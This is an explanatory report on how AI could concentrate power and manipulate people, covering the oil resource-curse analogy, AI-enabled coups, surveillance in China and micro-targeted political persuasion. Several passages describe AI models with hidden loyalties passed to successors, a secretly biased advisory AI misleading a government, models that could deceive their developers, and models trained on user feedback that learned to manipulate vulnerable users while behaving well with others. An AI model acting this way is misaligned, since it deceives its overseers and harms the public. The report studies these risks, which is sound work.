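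Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s but a clear one after about 1980, even when they compared each country with itself over time. From 1980 on, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 worth per person a year. Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments nationalised their oil industries. Until then, a handful of foreign companies had kept most of the profits.

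This explains the disagreement well but has not ended it. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) mentions that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democratic despite being major producers.

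*Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) may explain some of these mixed results. It examines what happened when the world price of a country's main export changed, since one country's politics rarely affects that price. Windfalls had no effect on democracies and almost none on secure dictatorships, but they made less secure autocracies more repressive. Overall, the evidence suggests that oil helps some autocrats stay in power, at least since about 1980, but gives little reason to think that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

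Where oil does harm democracy, it may do so for reasons other than the state no longer needing its people. In Caselli and Tesei's model, where citizens' work plays no part, oil money makes holding office more valuable, so the ruler spends more on bribes and repression to keep it. Ross found that exports of food and other farm products, which employ far more people than oil does, did not make countries less democratic. That fits the argument that citizens keep political influence when their work is needed, but it could also be because farming profits usually go to private owners rather than the government.

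### How similar is money from AI?

Like oil, AI takes a lot of capital to produce and could bring in a great deal of money while employing few people. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If a government taxed all income at the same rate and had no other taxes, labour's share of income would have to fall to 25% before the government relied on capital as much as Saudi Arabia relies on oil. Labour's share in the United States is still roughly 50% to 60%, depending on the measure.

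AI could weaken citizens' political influence more than oil does, for two reasons. First, oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them, but AI will not run out. Second, even the richest oil state has to keep some soldiers and tax inspectors loyal because oil can't do their work, but AI might be able to.

But a government can't seize AI profits as easily as it can seize an oil field. Most countries have no leading AI company, and Carvalho expects US companies to shift their profits into tax havens. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little harm to democracy while foreign companies kept the profits. A government that couldn't tax AI profits would likewise have no windfall to spend on repression. It might also be unable to replace the taxes its unemployed citizens had stopped paying. The US government would have to bargain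 with the AI companies for revenue, and Carvalho thinks they would demand a say in how it was spent. The companies might then gain more power than the government.

Wealth may offer some protection too. Ross estimated that if a country of 20 million people found a field that produced $10 billion of oil a year, it would lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its income was $800 a person, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. This is mildly reassuring for rich democracies, but the same field is a much smaller share of a richer economy, whereas AI could come to dominate even the richest economies.

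### Pensioners, Norway and the courts

Pensioners do no paid work and can't strike, yet elected governments are often afraid to cut their pensions, which shows that votes alone can protect people. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and would otherwise have to support their parents. Carvalho argues that employers and governments first accepted pensions because they needed workers. Pensions are therefore good evidence that a group can keep its benefits without working, but weaker evidence that a whole population could.

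Norway has become one of the world's richest countries through oil and is still democratic. Drago and Laine reply that few countries could copy Norway, which had honest officials, effective courts and a critical press before it found oil. But the objection doesn't depend on Norway alone, because Caselli and Tesei found that windfalls did no political harm in democracies generally. A better reply is that the Norwegian state has always needed its citizens. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people still staff its ministries, police and army. Norway is evidence that a democracy can survive a windfall, but no country has yet tested whether a democracy can survive when its people's work is unnecessary.

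Oman is a different kind of exception. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are both autocracies, and each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. So people can have leverage over a ruler who doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that people would keep this leverage over a ruler who had AI surveillance and armed drones.

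Votes and courts can bind a government even if citizens cannot strike, but only as long as someone enforces the results. A president who loses an election has to leave because officials, police and soldiers stop obeying, and courts rely on the same people to carry out their rulings. If AI did their jobs, enforcement would depend on whom the AI obeyed. AI that followed the law might restrain a president better than people do, since it would not take bribes or fear for its career. But if it obeyed whoever was in office, the country would have to rely on a defeated president choosing to leave.

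### How much automation would it take?

The argument depends most on the claim that rulers would take away people's rights, or let those rights become meaningless, once they no longer needed people's work. The evidence for this is weakest in established democracies, where oil money has done little harm, and stronger in insecure autocracies, where people have fewer rights to lose.

Making people's work unnecessary would also take a great deal of automation. If AI did nine-tenths of all work but people still ran the power stations, those people could bring the country to a halt by striking. But they might not use that power on everyone else's behalf. By the logic of selectorate theory, a ruler could pay those workers well and neglect everyone else, so most citizens could lose their leverage before AI could do all work.

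AI has not come close to this level, and it may never reach it. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Carvalho adds that people's skills might decline. A student who reads that AI beats 85% of programmers may decide not to learn programming, and if enough students do the same, AI will beat a larger share of the next generation without having improved. This is speculation, but such a decline would lower the level of ability AI needs to replace people.

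A ruler who only wants to prevent a revolt needs much less. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases help suppress it. Police officers still have to make the arrests, and they can refuse. Replacing the officers would take capable robots, which Drago and Laine expect to arrive later than AI that can do office work.

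## How could a small group use AI to seize or keep power?

Anyone who wants to seize a country, or to rule it against its people's wishes, needs help from many people. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials carry out decrees and police make arrests, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers got inside anyway and voted the decree down within three hours of the declaration. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag them out and that he had not done so.

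A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. If each person independently has a 1% chance of warning a journalist or a judge, a plot among 10 people has about a 90% chance of staying secret, while a plot among 500 has less than a 1% chance. In practice, people's decisions influence one another. An officer who expects a coup to succeed may go along with it to avoid ending up on the losing side. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

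AI could help a small group seize or keep power by doing the work of people who might otherwise refuse to cooperate. This could happen while most citizens still have jobs, because a coup depends on far fewer people than an economy does.

### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors for such coups: AI workers that are loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden inside AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, discusses the danger in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

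A president might openly insist that the AI in ministries and the armed forces obey the president personally. AI trained only to obey would follow illegal orders too, but the demand could sound reasonable because governments expect their staff to follow orders. If the president later cancelled an election, the AI would help enforce the decision, and it would already have replaced many of the officials who might have objected.

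The head of an AI company could also have a model trained with a hidden loyalty, so that it secretly served them while appearing to work normally for everyone else. If that model helped to build its successor, it could pass the loyalty on. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that a hidden loyalty would threaten a whole country if its government and army came to rely on the company's models. Both would be more likely to rely on them if the company was far ahead of its competitors. Its lead would also make the loyalty harder to find, because outsiders would have to search for it with weaker AI.

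There is no known case of such a loyalty in a government's AI. Some owners have steered what their chatbots say about politics, but that is much cruder, and users can see the answers and complain.

Exclusive access means a small group can use AI that nobody else has. Hadshar suggests thinking of advanced AI as staff. If one company suddenly gained tens of millions of workers who never slept, while courts, newspapers and rival companies stayed the same size, it could analyse events and plan much better than any of them. The small group might be the company's executives or the officials running a secret government project.

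Each risk factor is more dangerous when combined with another. A president with personally loyal AI would gain less from it if the courts and the opposition had equally good AI to help them expose a plan to seize power. A company with the best AI in the world would likewise gain less from it if that AI refused to break the law.

### Taking control without a coup

In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, updated in December 2025, Hadshar argues that besides seizing power suddenly, a small group could become too rich for anyone to control, or could stop other people from finding out what it was doing. She worries most about these things happening together. A group that controls a government can enrich itself, its money can buy more political influence, and people who don't understand what is going on can't organise to stop it.

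She illustrates this with a story about an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 its models learn to do AI research as well as people. Competitors in China and elsewhere are only months behind, so the US government puts all American AI development under one secret council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president then proposes to block a merger between Apex and another big developer. The council's AI, which is secretly biased towards Apex, forecasts economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger fails. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of which come from the same two companies, and hear that the merger is in the national interest. The proposal fails. By 2035 Apex's executives are able to take over openly but no longer need to.

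The most plausible part of the story is that fear of losing to China leads the government to end competition at home, even though competition between countries might be expected to keep any one company in check. It is harder to believe that nobody would notice for six years. Foreign governments and newspapers would have AI from developers with no reason to favour Apex, and could use it to check the council's forecasts. Hadshar says interference with what people know is the least studied of the dangers she describes, and that people's defences against persuasion may already be quite good.

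At the extreme, one company or country could become richer than the rest of the world combined. No company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income. If one did, and then doubled its income every year while everyone else's grew by 3%, it would have more than half the total after seven years and over 99% after fourteen. But it would need land, energy and customers, and the people who controlled access to them could demand a share of the gains. Hadshar accepts that many complications make this less likely.

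Power gained with AI might also last longer than an ordinary dictatorship. Dictators die, and their own officers sometimes overthrow them, but AI could go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. If one government dominated the world, no foreign power could defeat it either. Hadshar also says such a regime might be less brutal, because rulers jail and torture opponents partly out of fear of losing power, and a completely secure ruler would have less to fear.

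### What facial recognition has done in China

Facial recognition already helps the Chinese government suppress protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system that would cover at least 30 million people. The researchers compared these purchases with 9,267 local protests, political demands and threats, such as threats to boycott, that news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

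Purchases were only slightly higher just before an outbreak of unrest but much higher in the three months after it, which suggests that the police were responding to unrest rather than preparing for it.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues predicted when unrest was likely in each place by combining 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility, with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where the police already had more facial recognition.

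Police AI did weaken the effect of weather on protests. An increase in police AI of one standard deviation, a unit based on how much places typically differ from the average, reduced the effect by about a quarter. For example, if favourable weather would normally bring four extra protests, it would bring only three. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half, although cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because places with more police AI were richer or better run.

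The figure of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest analysis, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to about half. The result is somewhat firmer when the researchers adjust for differences in population.

Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small example of AI reducing the number of people a government needs for repression, though the government still needs officers to make arrests.

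The study can't show what the same systems would do in other countries, because China already had a powerful police force, state control of the media and courts that answer to the ruling party. In a democracy, a court could forbid the police to scan crowds, or voters could remove the government that bought the system. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that even China's political stability comes mainly from AI. They studied local unrest, so we can't tell whether facial recognition would stop a national uprising.

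Counting unrest from news reports is another weakness. If police forces with more AI were also better at keeping protests out of the news, facial recognition would look more effective than it is. But censorship probably doesn't explain the results, because they were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

China's spending on surveillance may help other governments buy better surveillance. Companies that won security contracts in places with recent unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses. They were also more likely to start exporting, although only about 1% of the companies with such contracts exported between 2014 and 2021. Beraja and colleagues suggest that repression and innovation can support each other, because the government buys AI to control unrest, and its money and data help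 companies build better AI.

### How capable the AI would have to be

Facial recognition is old technology by 2026 standards. Most ways of seizing power with AI would require far more capable systems, and they differ in how many people would still have to cooperate.

| Route to power | What AI would have to do | Whose cooperation is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Watching opponents | Recognise faces and read messages | Police who make arrests |
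| Replacing disloyal officials | Most office work, with little supervision | Soldiers and police |
| Gaining control through wealth and information | Much of the economy's work, and advising citizens and politicians | Voters and politicians who don't resist |
| Military coup | The work of enough soldiers to take the capital | Other army units, which must stay out of it |
| Ruling by force against the whole country | Nearly all the work of the armed forces and administration | Hardly anyone's |
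| Overpowering a government from outside | Strategy, persuasion and weapons design far beyond human ability | Hardly anyone's |

Only the first of these routes is clearly possible with the AI of December 2026. Language models have made it more powerful because they can also read people's messages. Replacing officials is partly possible, since AI agents can do many office tasks but can't yet run a ministry without people. The last route would take superintelligence.

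How much AI a military coup would need depends on whether the rest of the army would resist. If other units stayed in their barracks, as they have in some past coups, a small automated force might be enough. If they were likely to fight back, the plotters would need to automate much more of the armed forces or disable the units that opposed them.

Hadshar's warning about extreme power concentration is about AI systems that can do most or all human work. She told 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't be very concerned about it if AI never got better than it was at the time. She would still expect a few companies to have a lot of influence, but within the range of historical precedent.

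### The unreleased models of 2026

Exclusive access already exists in a mild form. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, says that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People in and around the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

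A mathematician at Anthropic used one of these models, a research version of Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, has certified the proof as correct. The result shows how capable the unreleased models are, but their progress in cybersecurity and AI research matters more for seizing or keeping power, because a mathematical proof doesn't help a company control a government. According to IT之家, unreleased models played a part in several serious security incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Skill in AI research could also help a company extend its lead.

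The companies say they can't be sure the models are safe enough to release, which is very different from planning to seize power. But the effect on access is the same whatever the motive. If the best models stayed inside two companies for years, courts, journalists and most officials would have to use weaker AI to check what the companies were doing. Releasing the models to everyone would remove the companies' advantage but would also give criminals access to the models.

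For now, the difficulty of controlling AI models may discourage their misuse. IT之家 reports that researchers have not found a technical way to control the most powerful models, and one researcher warns that models much smarter than people could deceive them. An executive who used such a model against a government couldn't be sure it would hand over the power it had won. Hadshar makes the same point in her profile. This protection would disappear if researchers learned to make AI reliably obedient without limiting what its owners could tell it to do.

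### Rivals, insiders and slow-moving armies

Almost everyone would lose if a small group took control, including most people who are powerful today. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each have good reason to expose a rival's plot, and so would foreign governments. Having several companies with similar models is therefore much safer than having one with a long lead. This safeguard could fail if automated research turned a lead of a few months into a much longer one, if a government merged the rivals, as in Hadshar's story, or if the plotters kept their plans secret from competitors.

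Staff could reveal that a model had been trained with a hidden loyalty. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills about models that the companies had not released, so even sensitive information is hard to keep inside a large company. But training a model with a hidden loyalty might need only a handful of engineers, and a plot among 10 people is much easier to hide than one among 500. As AI takes over more of the work at these companies, fewer employees will be able to notice anything wrong, and stronger protection for whistleblowers would help only while some of those employees remained.

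Courts can be effective too. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months after he declared martial law. But lawmakers and soldiers had already stopped him by then, and a court can't do much against a coup that has succeeded. Courts have a better chance earlier on. If a president commissioned military AI that obeyed one person, there would be contracts and technical documents, and a court or parliament could block the project before the army used the system. Judges would find it much harder to deal with an AI system whose loyalty was undocumented.

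Armed forces may also be slow to hand over important jobs to AI, because an enemy could hack an automated unit and a faulty one could fire on its own side. Generals might also be reluctant to give up power to a machine that somebody else controlled. But a war, or the fear of falling behind a rival power, could make them hurry. Hadshar thinks such competition could lead governments to use military AI before testing it properly.

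Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI, and established democracies have hardly ever had successful coups of any kind. This is weak evidence that an AI coup will never happen, because the AI that could replace soldiers and officials doesn't exist yet. It also means that nobody can estimate the risk from past events, as they could for an ordinary coup. Early signs would include changes in who controls military and government AI, whether legislators and courts can use models as good as those presidents and company heads have, and how many people still have to agree before an order takes effect.

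## How does micro-targeted manipulation work?

In Hadshar's story about Apex AI, citizens accept the company's growing power because their AI advisers tell them it is in the national interest. Campaigns, companies and criminals could use AI similarly for smaller ends, such as winning an election or selling a bogus investment, by sending each person a different message.

### Tailored messages can be honest

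Micro-targeting can serve honest persuasion as well as manipulation, and a manipulative message can be the same for everybody.

| | Same message for everyone | Message tailored to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A party's published manifesto | Telling students about the party's plans for student benefits |
| Manipulation | A television advert with a forged quotation | Alarming fake news about immigration, sent to people already worried about it |

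The student benefits example comes from *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025). Such messages can help voters by telling them about policies that affect them. The fake news example comes from *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025), which describes a hypothetical case in which a foreign government sends a worried person a series of articles about tens of thousands of approaching immigrants.

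Tailoring messages to individuals is much older than AI. Before mass media, a local priest might visit parishioners at home to tell them which party to vote for and why (*The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe*, 2025), but he could do this in only one parish.

### From data to message and back

A campaign that wants to win over drivers might go through five steps:

1. Collect data about people and infer their traits, for example that someone drives a long way to work.
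2. Write a message that suits those traits, such as a promise to cut fuel tax.
3. Deliver it as an advert, an email or a reply in a chat.
4. Measure the response, such as a click, a donation or a change of opinion.
5. Adjust the message or the audience, and repeat.

Before language models, a campaign needed analysts to build statistical models of voters, and it needed writers to produce each version of an advert. Most campaigns could therefore afford only a few versions for a few large groups. A language model can write a new version for every person at very little cost. Language models have also changed how campaigns can infer traits, deliver messages and measure responses.

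### Inferring politics from ordinary conversation

People reveal their politics even when they talk about something else. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave language models posts from the debating site Debate.org and the forum Reddit, and asked them to guess whether each writer was a Republican or a Democrat. Using only posts in non-political categories, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit, where random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect guessing scores 1. Posts about religion, economics or health revealed more than posts about sport or music. Mentions of Taylor Swift or Tesla also helped, because both have become politically charged.

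GPT-4o did this without special training, whereas earlier methods needed large sets of training examples. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) found that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from Reddit profiles with up to 85% accuracy, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do it.

A single piece of writing is usually a weak guide to a person's politics. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites evidence that models can infer political preferences from one tweet, but in Lee and colleagues' Reddit data GPT-4o scored only 0.61 when it judged non-political texts one at a time. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined each user's texts and relied on the guesses GPT-4o was most confident about. It would probably be lower for the general public, because the Reddit users were popular members of partisan forums and people with mild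 or mixed views would be harder to classify.

Conversations with a chatbot can reveal much more about a person than a few public posts. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask, averaging 90 queries each. Two models then inferred each student's political views from these conversations. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were rated at least somewhat accurate by 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 45%. A dishonest operator could also have a chatbot draw out personal details with harmless-looking questions, a danger that *Beyond Memorization* explores.

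### Replies in real time

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. In an experiment reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. One participant said that education should go first to people who had contributed to the community. The chatbot replied that undocumented students' families often pay local taxes. The participant then said that the students should have followed the legal requirements, and the chatbot answered that many of them have no legal route.

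The chatbot used each of the participant's objections to choose its next argument. This was persuasion because the participant could judge the arguments. A dishonest chatbot, however, could use the same method to find out which lie someone would believe.

Conversation also makes it easier to measure how people respond to persuasion. David Rand, a co-author of a study of political adverts, explains in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that a company selling products online knows who bought them, but a campaign rarely has reliable information about how people voted. In a chat, people say what they think as they go along. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 argue with people in 255 short conversations and asked them to report their beliefs before, during and after each one. A developer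 could use such records to train a model on the arguments that worked, although what people say in a chat may not match how they vote.

Training a model on users' reactions can teach it to manipulate them, even if its developers never intended this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who tested such a model on typical users would probably notice nothing wrong. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products.

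### How much can targeting add?

Targeting is worth the trouble only if different people respond best to different messages. Its benefit is:

gain = average effect when each person gets their best message − average effect of the best single message

Suppose that half of a campaign's audience are parents and half are pensioners. The table shows how many points each of two messages moves each group's support for a policy, on a 0–100 scale.

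| Who gets what | Parents | Pensioners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Message B for everyone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A for parents, B for pensioners | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

The best single message, A, moves people by 3 points on average and targeting moves them by 3.5, so the gain from targeting is 0.5 points. If B moved pensioners by only 1 point, A would be the best message for both groups and the gain would be zero. Parents would still respond to A twice as strongly as pensioners, but knowing this would not help the campaign choose which message to send.

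Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, work out what determines the gain when responses vary from person to person. If two messages are equally good on average and responses follow a normal distribution, perfect targeting gains

0.399 × σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's responses to a message, or how much those responses vary. The correlation ρ is 0 if a person's response to one message doesn't help predict their response to the other, and 1 if the two always rise and fall together. If σ is 10 points, the gain is 5.6 points when ρ is 0 but only 1.8 points when ρ is 0.9. Targeting therefore achieves little if the same people are easy to persuade whatever the message.

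Shchetkina and Berman also analysed two large trials of text messages encouraging flu vaccination. Targeting improved on the best single message by 4% in one trial and 18% in the other, where the data included people's vaccination history. Targeting may help less in politics, since Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) notes in *Does Microtargeting Work?* that political adverts tend to have small and uniform effects. In Rand's study, choosing adverts by one trait, such as party, could make them 70% more effective than the best single advert, but using more traits brought no further gain.

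The formula also assumes that the campaign knows which message suits each person. If it mistook a quarter of the parents for pensioners and a quarter of the pensioners for parents, targeting in the example would average 3 points, no better than sending A to everyone. GPT-4o's scores on non-political posts correspond to guessing wrong roughly 20% to 30% of the time, so such mistakes could easily cancel a small gain. The campaign could limit the damage by sending A to anyone it was unsure about. Mistakes may also cause resentment. *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) found that voters who received an appeal meant for another group penalised the candidate enough to cancel the benefit of targeting.

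### Most people never join the conversation

Even a very persuasive chatbot can't influence people who ignore it. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that a campaign invites one million voters to talk to its chatbot. If 5% of them have a conversation and 3% of those change their vote, the campaign gains:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 1,500 votes

The campaign gains another 150 votes if personalisation makes the conversations 10% more effective, but another 1,500 if personalisation instead persuades twice as many people to have a conversation.

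In practice, 5% may be hard to reach. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each vote gained, compared with $100 for video adverts. This comparison strongly favours the chatbot. It assumes that conversations would work as well in real life as in the experiment, but that adverts would have only 1% of their experimental effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, each vote gained through adverts would cost about $7.

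A company whose assistant people already use has much less trouble reaching them. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026). People who ask an assistant about an election start the conversation themselves. Fraudsters can also manage with low response rates, because a few victims may bring in enough money, whereas a political campaign usually needs thousands of votes.

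### Cambridge Analytica

Much of the public fear of micro-targeting dates from 2018, when news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their informed consent. The company had become interested in Cambridge University research that predicted people's personalities from the Facebook pages they "liked". The researchers thought their algorithm might judge someone's personality better than that person's friends or even spouse.

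*Opinion of the Commission*, written by Commissioner Noah Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission, describes how Cambridge Analytica got its data. In 2014 the company worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge researcher with a Facebook app that paid people a few dollars to take a survey and share their Facebook data. Half of them refused to share it at first, so the app added a statement that it would not download their names or anything else that identified them, but it still collected their Facebook IDs.

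Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the app. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data on their friends, another 50 to 65 million people. Kogan trained an algorithm on the survey answers, then used it to score the friends, who had never taken the survey. The Commission ruled that the company had deceived the app's users. The company, by then bankrupt, did not contest the case, so no court examined the facts at a trial.

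Cambridge Analytica's parent group advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), Britain's data protection regulator, seized the group's computers and concluded this was probably an exaggeration. The group's largest collection seems to have had about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, and the group had Facebook likes for about 30 million. It analysed its data mostly with standard software that anyone could download. The ICO thought the group's predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not helped to train the models, and found that some of the group's staff doubted the predictions.

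The ICO also found that the group had not taken part in Britain's 2016 Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries, and that the data Kogan supplied covered US voters. It suspected that the data had played some part in that year's US presidential election, but could not establish which campaign used which data. Personal data was misused, but there is no good evidence that this changed an election.

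Predicting someone's personality is also much easier than changing their vote. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used generative AI to match political adverts to readers' personalities and found a small but consistent benefit. They estimated that matching would persuade about 2,500 more people per 100,000. But they measured how persuasive people found the adverts, and Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings are a poor guide to whether opinions change.

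Cambridge Analytica and its parent group spent over $500,000 on the app and on analysing its data. A company that runs a chatbot already has its users' conversations, and a language model can infer traits from them without a survey.

### Private promises and vulnerable people

When a candidate makes a promise on television, opponents and journalists can compare it with the candidate's other promises. In private messages, the same candidate could promise drivers a lower fuel tax and environmentalists a higher one, and neither group would see the contradiction. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) models a challenger who never says anything false but can tell each group only part of the truth. For example, a candidate might not have to lie to pensioners, but could tell them about a rise in pensions without mentioning the tax that would pay for it. Journalists can sometimes collect adverts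 from different voters, but chatbot conversations are much harder to find. Somewhat reassuringly, Hersh and Schaffner found that voters rarely prefer such narrow promises to general ones.

Some AI assistants already give different political answers to users with different politics. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, in which fictional users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took whichever side the user favoured, while xAI's Grok did this only for conservatives. Google's Gemma refused to take a position for anyone, and Anthropic's Claude took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six took the same position for everyone.

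These differences don't show that the companies are trying to win votes. Models learn to agree with people partly because the people who rate their answers during training prefer it. But users can't tell from their own conversations that others get different answers, and a company can change those answers without notice. Timoneda found that an older version of Grok had agreed with liberals about abortion, too.

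Exploiting vulnerable people can do serious harm even if the average effect is tiny. If a tactic moves 2% of people by 50 points and has no effect on anyone else, its average effect is only 1 point, so a study that reported only the average would make it look weak. People may tell a chatbot that they are lonely, recently bereaved or in debt, which makes them easier to find than they were from Facebook likes.

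Telling people they are being targeted may not protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people political adverts matched to their personalities, along with pop-up warnings. The matched adverts were still more persuasive than unmatched ones.

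## How much does personalisation add to AI persuasion in experiments?

AI may be able to change people's minds without knowing anything about them, so researchers have to compare the same AI with and without personal data to measure what the data adds. Such comparisons mostly find that it adds little or nothing. Conversations with AI can shift political opinions a lot even without personal data, but in the one long experiment in everyday use, hidden persuasion had hardly any effect.

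### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between people whose chatbot tried to persuade them and a control group whose chatbot didn't.

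A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6 points for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for nine minutes on average.

The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They told the model how the person had rated the issue and why, trained models on conversations that came with such details, and used the details to choose between possible replies. The last two methods also used nine facts such as age, gender and political party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64 points, so the benefit is probably real but small. None of the methods added more than 1 point.

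Other changes to the chatbot mattered much more:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much compute to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using a version of GPT-4o with newer post-training | 3.5 |

Post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned from a huge amount of general text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27%. In one post-training method, the researchers used over 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small open model, of a kind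 that can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, and no company's safeguards would stop it. The method added only about 0.6 points to the persuasiveness of the leading commercial models.

Even a chatbot without a profile can respond to what people tell it. The figure of 0.43 points therefore measures only how much a profile adds to a conversation that is already partly tailored, not the value of everything a chatbot can learn about someone.

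### Facts, including false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight different sets of instructions, including to tell stories or to appeal to the person's moral values. Models told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to moral values moved opinion by less than 8.3 points.

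Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the experiments, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers. When instructed to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, far more than most people could produce from memory.

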